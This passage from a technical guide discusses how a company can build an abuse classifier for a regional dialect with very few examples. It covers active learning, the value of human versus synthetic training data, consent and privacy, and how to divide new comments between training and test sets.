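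Active learning uses the classifier's predictions to choose which comments people label next. In its most common form, the company labels the comments whose predicted probability of abuse is closest to 50%, retrains the classifier and repeats. This avoids labeling comments the classifier already handles well. But it can miss confident mistakes, which are typical of a classifier that has learned a shortcut. If the classifier gives "Ey up, tha daft apeth" a 91% chance of being abusive, that comment won't be selected. Choosing comments on which several different classifiers disagree might help, unless they all learned the same shortcut. If the company can label only a few dozen comments, it is safer to start by choosing dialect comments at random. Comments chosen for their difficulty are also unsuitable for testing, because the classifier will be less accurate on them than on ordinary comments.

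The company could label every new dialect comment but only one in a hundred of the others. If it records these rates, it can still calculate accuracy for the whole site by giving each labelled non-dialect comment a weight of 100.

The company could also pay dialect speakers to write examples. They would know words and situations that no search list contains, and could write pairs that differ only in whether "daft" is friendly. Such pairs are useful for testing one particular weakness, but they can't show how often it matters, because people paid to write abuse may write it differently from people who are angry. Dialect speakers should also label the comments found in the archive, preferably two speakers per comment, so that the company can see where they disagree.

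### What a real example is worth

All this work has to compete with synthetic comments that cost almost nothing. Ashok and May estimated the exchange rate for two kinds of task, checking claims against a text and answering questions about one. They first measured how performance grew with the number of synthetic training examples *x*, using the curve

performance = *a*₀ + *a*₁ log *x*.

Then they added 200 human-written examples and calculated how many extra synthetic ones would have given the same improvement.

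| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

On WANLI, buying a human example would therefore make sense if it cost less than about 85 synthetic ones. The figures are very rough. If a tenfold increase in synthetic data improves performance by only one point, a one-point measurement error changes the estimate by a factor of ten. Ashok and May advise against taking the largest numbers literally.

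Their other experiment is easier to interpret. They kept the training set at a fixed size and replaced human examples with synthetic ones. Replacing up to 90% usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did much more harm. In sets of 5,000, replacing just 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. The first real examples therefore helped the most, which is encouraging for a company that has only five real examples.

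Results for small languages are similar. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human-labelled and synthetic training data in languages with different amounts of available text. Performance kept rising with more human-labelled data but levelled off with more synthetic data. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% for languages with little or moderate text and up to 5% for those with plenty. A regional dialect is probably closer to the first group.

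The strongest counterexample comes from *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), which trains small models for phones. In spam detection, a model scored 0.637 with 100 real examples and 0.935 after 362 synthetic ones were added, close to the 0.944 it scored with 4,045 mostly real examples. However, large language models have already learned a lot about spam. When the same method was used to sort text into 28 emotions, with fewer than four real examples of each, the score was 16% lower than with the full data. The dialect resembles the emotion task in its number of examples, and the model may have learned less about it than about spam or emotions.

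### Consent and privacy

Collecting text from a small group raises privacy and consent problems that synthetic text seems to avoid. The people who posted the archived comments may never have agreed to their use in training. Just recording who writes in the dialect can reveal where someone comes from, and in a small community a single phrase may identify its author. If the company commissions comments, it can explain the purpose, ask for consent and pay for the work. People who read or write abuse about their own community also need to be free to stop.

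These duties still apply to synthetic comments, because they can reveal the real comments they were made from. The attack on SMOTE described earlier recovered most of the real minority records. If a speaker withdraws consent, the company should also delete the synthetic comments made from that person's text, which is another reason to record the source of each synthetic comment.

Kulynych and colleagues describe differential privacy, a formal protection that requires that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the distribution of the output. It works by adding random noise, which harms small groups most. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of 1.4. That hardly affects a count of 4,000, but it could change the count of comments containing "tha" from 4 to 2 or 6.

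### Dividing 50 new comments

Suppose the company finds 50 new abusive dialect comments. Each one it uses for training leaves fewer for testing, which makes the test less precise. The table assumes, as in an earlier example, that dialect abuse comes in 20 equally common kinds. The last column shows the smallest gain that could pass McNemar's test, which is six comments changing for the better and none for the worse.

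| New comments for testing | Comments for training, with the original 5 | Kinds of abuse in training | Interval if 80% are caught | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 18.0 | 49–94% | 60 points |
| 20 | 35 | 16.7 | 58–92% | 30 points |
| 30 | 25 | 14.5 | 63–90% | 20 points |
| 40 | 15 | 10.7 | 65–90% | 15 points |
| 50 | 5 | 4.5 | 67–89% | 12 points |

Raising the number of test comments from 10 to 30 narrows the interval from 45 points to 28 and leaves the training set with 3.5 fewer kinds of abuse. Going from 30 to 50 narrows the interval by only another 6 points and removes another 10 kinds. Using 30 comments for testing and 20 for training is therefore a reasonable division. The test comments should be as close to a random sample as the company can manage, but the training comments can come from targeted searches. All comments by the same author should go in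 the same set.

The test also needs harmless dialect comments, or a classifier that flags everything in the dialect would get a perfect score. These are much easier to find, so the company can collect 30 or more without taking any away from training.

It probably shouldn't set aside a third portion for tuning. Piedboeuf and Langlais averaged 78.6 when they trained on copies of all their available examples for a few passes, and about 66 when they held some back to decide when to stop. Holding back 10 examples lowered the average as much as holding back 250, so the difference probably came from the training schedule rather than the lost examples. The result still suggests that a fixed, short schedule can work without validation data.

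Even 30 test comments are too few to distinguish two methods that differ by 10 points. If synthetic comments and plain copies score about the same, the company has no reason to prefer the synthetic ones, but it can still use the test to judge whether the classifier is good enough to use. After deciding, it can add the 30 comments to the training set and retrain with the same settings, so that the new classifier learns from all 55 abusive comments. The next abusive comments that arrive can form a new test set.
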